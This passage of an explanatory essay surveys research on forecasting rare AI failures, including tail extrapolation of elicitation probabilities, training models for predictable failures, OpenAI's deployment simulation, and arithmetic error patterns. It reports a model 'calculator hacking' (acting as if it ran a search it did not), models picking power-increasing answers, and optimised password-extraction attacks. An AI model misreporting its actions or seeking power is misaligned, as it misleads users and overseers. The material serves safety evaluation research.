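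Their own experiment shows how hard it is to remove the last errors. They trained a small Transformer on logic problems with every reasoning step written out. Its accuracy was 1.0 on problems generated in the same way as the training problems and 0.999 on problems generated in a different way. Writing out the steps almost closed the gap that Zhang and others had found between distributions.

The statistical view is enough when a developer knows which inputs the system will receive and can quantify the harm a mistake would do. A general-purpose assistant meets neither condition, so for such systems György and colleagues have the better argument about the goal, although they offer no proven way to reach it.

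### Forecasting failures from near misses

A developer who can't rule out failures may still be able to predict how often they will occur. Jones and colleagues do this by measuring how likely each test query is to cause one. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can usually get a safe response but occasionally a harmful one. The *elicitation probability* $p$ of a query is the chance that a response to it shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas.

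They convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. For many distributions, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at high scores:

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,\qquad a<0.$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment of $n$ queries, the highest score should be near the level that one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S=1/n$ gives

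$$Q(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p(n)=\exp\!\left(-e^{-Q(n)}\right).$$

(The published formula has the wrong sign for $b$. This version follows from the equation of the line.)

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.034 per cent, and the riskiest has 1.8 per cent. The values of $-\ln p$ are 8 and 4 respectively. The line through these two points has $a=-3.32$ and $b=-11.5$, and along it $-\ln p$ halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

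| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the riskiest query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.034% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.5 | 61% |

A tester who drew one response to each of the 1,000 queries would have about a 4 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour. The forecast is that a set of 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces it more than a third of the time.

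Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling many responses.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when it used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72 per cent and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the forecasts outside the factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

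The forecasting method did better on a task with higher probabilities. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant and measured how often each led a model to choose an undesirable answer to multiple-choice questions, such as one that would increase the model's own power. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

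These deployments were at most about a thousand times the size of the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they did not check this because they would have had to generate that many queries. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution.

The method can't use elicitation probabilities for a network with no randomness, because each input has a probability of 0 or 1. For an addition recogniser, a tester could use the margin as the risk score instead, but this works only if the margin shrinks near errors, as a search also requires.

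### Forecasts that are too high and too low

Even when the line is the right shape, the forecast tends to be higher than the worst case that occurs. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that this holds for almost any realistic test and deployment size. This is partly because the ten highest scores scatter around their expected values, which makes the fitted line flatter than the true one. A flatter line reaches higher scores when we extend it. Forecasting too high is the safer error, and it agrees with the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low only 34 per cent of the time.

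The forecast can be far too low when a small group of inputs is much riskier than the rest and the test contains none of them. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary inputs, and the line only continues their trend. This could happen, for example, with a network that adds correctly until a carry has to travel 30 positions. A random test would contain only shorter carries, and their scores might not indicate that the network fails at 30.

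Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation deliberately in two experiments. In one, they gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, a one-word password and told it never to reveal the password. They calculated the risk score from the probability that the model's next word would be the password. They wrote 1,870 prompts for each password, including six attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. On average, a test set of 44 prompts contains 0.14 of these attacks, and a deployment set of 891 contains about 2.9.

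They then trained the model to make its failures easier to forecast. At each step they split a pool of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They extended the line from the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, then adjusted the model to reduce the squared difference between the forecast and the actual scores. This training alone can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one illustrative run, the forecast chance of a leak for the worst prompt was 35 per cent before training, and the true figure was 93 per cent. After training, both were about 98 per cent. For the main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked adjustments that would raise an input's risk.

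The squared error of the forecast fell about 60-fold on passwords not used in training. Training the model directly to avoid leaks improved the forecast less than 20-fold. Both methods cut the leak probability of the worst prompt by a factor of about 10^40, but direct training changed the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations over 100 times as much as the other method did.

In the other experiment, a network steered through an 8 × 8 grid from a start to a goal. About 1 layout in 650 had many traps and the rest had none. A test set of 96 layouts had an 86 per cent chance of containing no layout with traps, and a deployment set of 1,920 had a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. The risk score here was the *regret*, how far the network's expected reward falls short of the best possible one. The table gives the results relative to the network before this extra training.

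| | Training for forecasts | Training to reduce regret |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.27 times | 1.18 times |
| Worst regret | 1/3.5 | 1/2.6 |
| Squared forecast error | 1/14 | 1/15 |
| Squared forecast error after a simple correction | 1/52 | 1/26 |

The correction is a formula with two constants, which Schwarzer and Niekum fitted to earlier forecasts and their outcomes. It reduced the squared error only sixfold when applied to the original network.

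In both experiments the training pools contained examples of the rare danger. Developers can't deliberately include examples of a failure they don't know about, so unknown failures can still be missed after this training. Both tasks were also small and artificial, and Schwarzer and Niekum leave open whether the method works for rare failures that arise naturally.

### Replaying real conversations

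The forecasts above require a test drawn from the same distribution as the inputs in use. A company that already has users can get close to this by reusing their conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. Automatic graders then counted how many of the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team compared the resulting forecasts with the rates measured after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in total.

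In the strictest test in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026 and revised them in April, before looking at the outcomes. Across this and earlier releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7.

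Even a forecast this accurate may add little if the rates hardly change between models. Williams and colleagues therefore compared their simulation's forecasts with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the result did not support their main hypothesis. It did better in the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with a smaller error in 8 of them.

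For disallowed content over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases with a large change. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, got 7 right.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and found that most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

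The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when the conversations came from a public collection from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ChatGPT traffic. Rates also changed while a single model was in use, often by more than they typically differed between one model and the next, although changes to the service may have caused some of this.

Replaying conversations makes the test more representative, but the sample still has to be large enough to contain the failure. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages in these experiments. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million simulated conversations. At a billion conversations a day, it would occur about 100 times daily.

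### Addition errors that may change from run to run

Language models also make mistakes when adding numbers, and these may differ in kind from the audited recognisers' errors. For *AI-rithmetic*, published in February 2026, researchers at Google asked several models to add two random numbers of the same length and write only the answer. They used 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

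The researchers attribute most of the mistakes to two kinds of error. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways, so that 555,555 + 123,456 becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456. In a close carry error, it carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. These two kinds account for 87.9 per cent of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 per cent of those of GPT-5 and 92.4 per cent of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate current models are.

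Misalignments depend partly on the length of the numbers. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, with one or two left over at the end if the length isn't a multiple of three, and it was more accurate when none were left over. Carry errors seem more random. To test this, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many carries each model got right before its first carry error. The counts were often close to what independent errors would produce.

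If a model's errors are random, it has no fixed failure region. Each input instead has its own probability of failure, $p(x)$. The average error rate is then

$$e=\mathbb E[p(X)],$$

and a test that runs each input once measures only this average. A score of 90 per cent could come from a model that always fails on a tenth of the inputs, or from one that fails a tenth of the time on every input.

Running each input twice can distinguish a model that always fails on a fixed 10 per cent of inputs from one that fails at random 10 per cent of the time on every input. If the two runs on an input are independent, the chance that both answers are wrong is $\mathbb E[p(X)^2]$, where $p(X)$ is the chance of a wrong answer on input $X$. This is 10 per cent for the first model and 1 per cent for the second.

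Taking a majority vote over repeated samples also reduces random errors. If each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong at most 2.8 per cent of the time and a majority of five at most 0.9 per cent. If the errors instead come from a fixed region covering 10 per cent of inputs, both figures stay at 10 per cent, because every run on an input in that region repeats the same mistake.

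The claim that repeated sampling would help the models in *AI-rithmetic* is an inference. *AI-rithmetic* measured whether errors were independent between positions in one answer, not between several answers to the same sum. A model with no randomness could produce the same pattern if its errors depended on the digits in a complicated way. Misalignments may also recur when a model sees the same numbers again, since they depend partly on length. A tester can check for repeated errors by asking for each sum several times and comparing which digits are wrong.

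Code can avoid both kinds of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate when it could run short programs, but it still made mistakes when it didn't run one or miscopied the result. A tester therefore has to check the answers that reach the user, even when the programs are exact.
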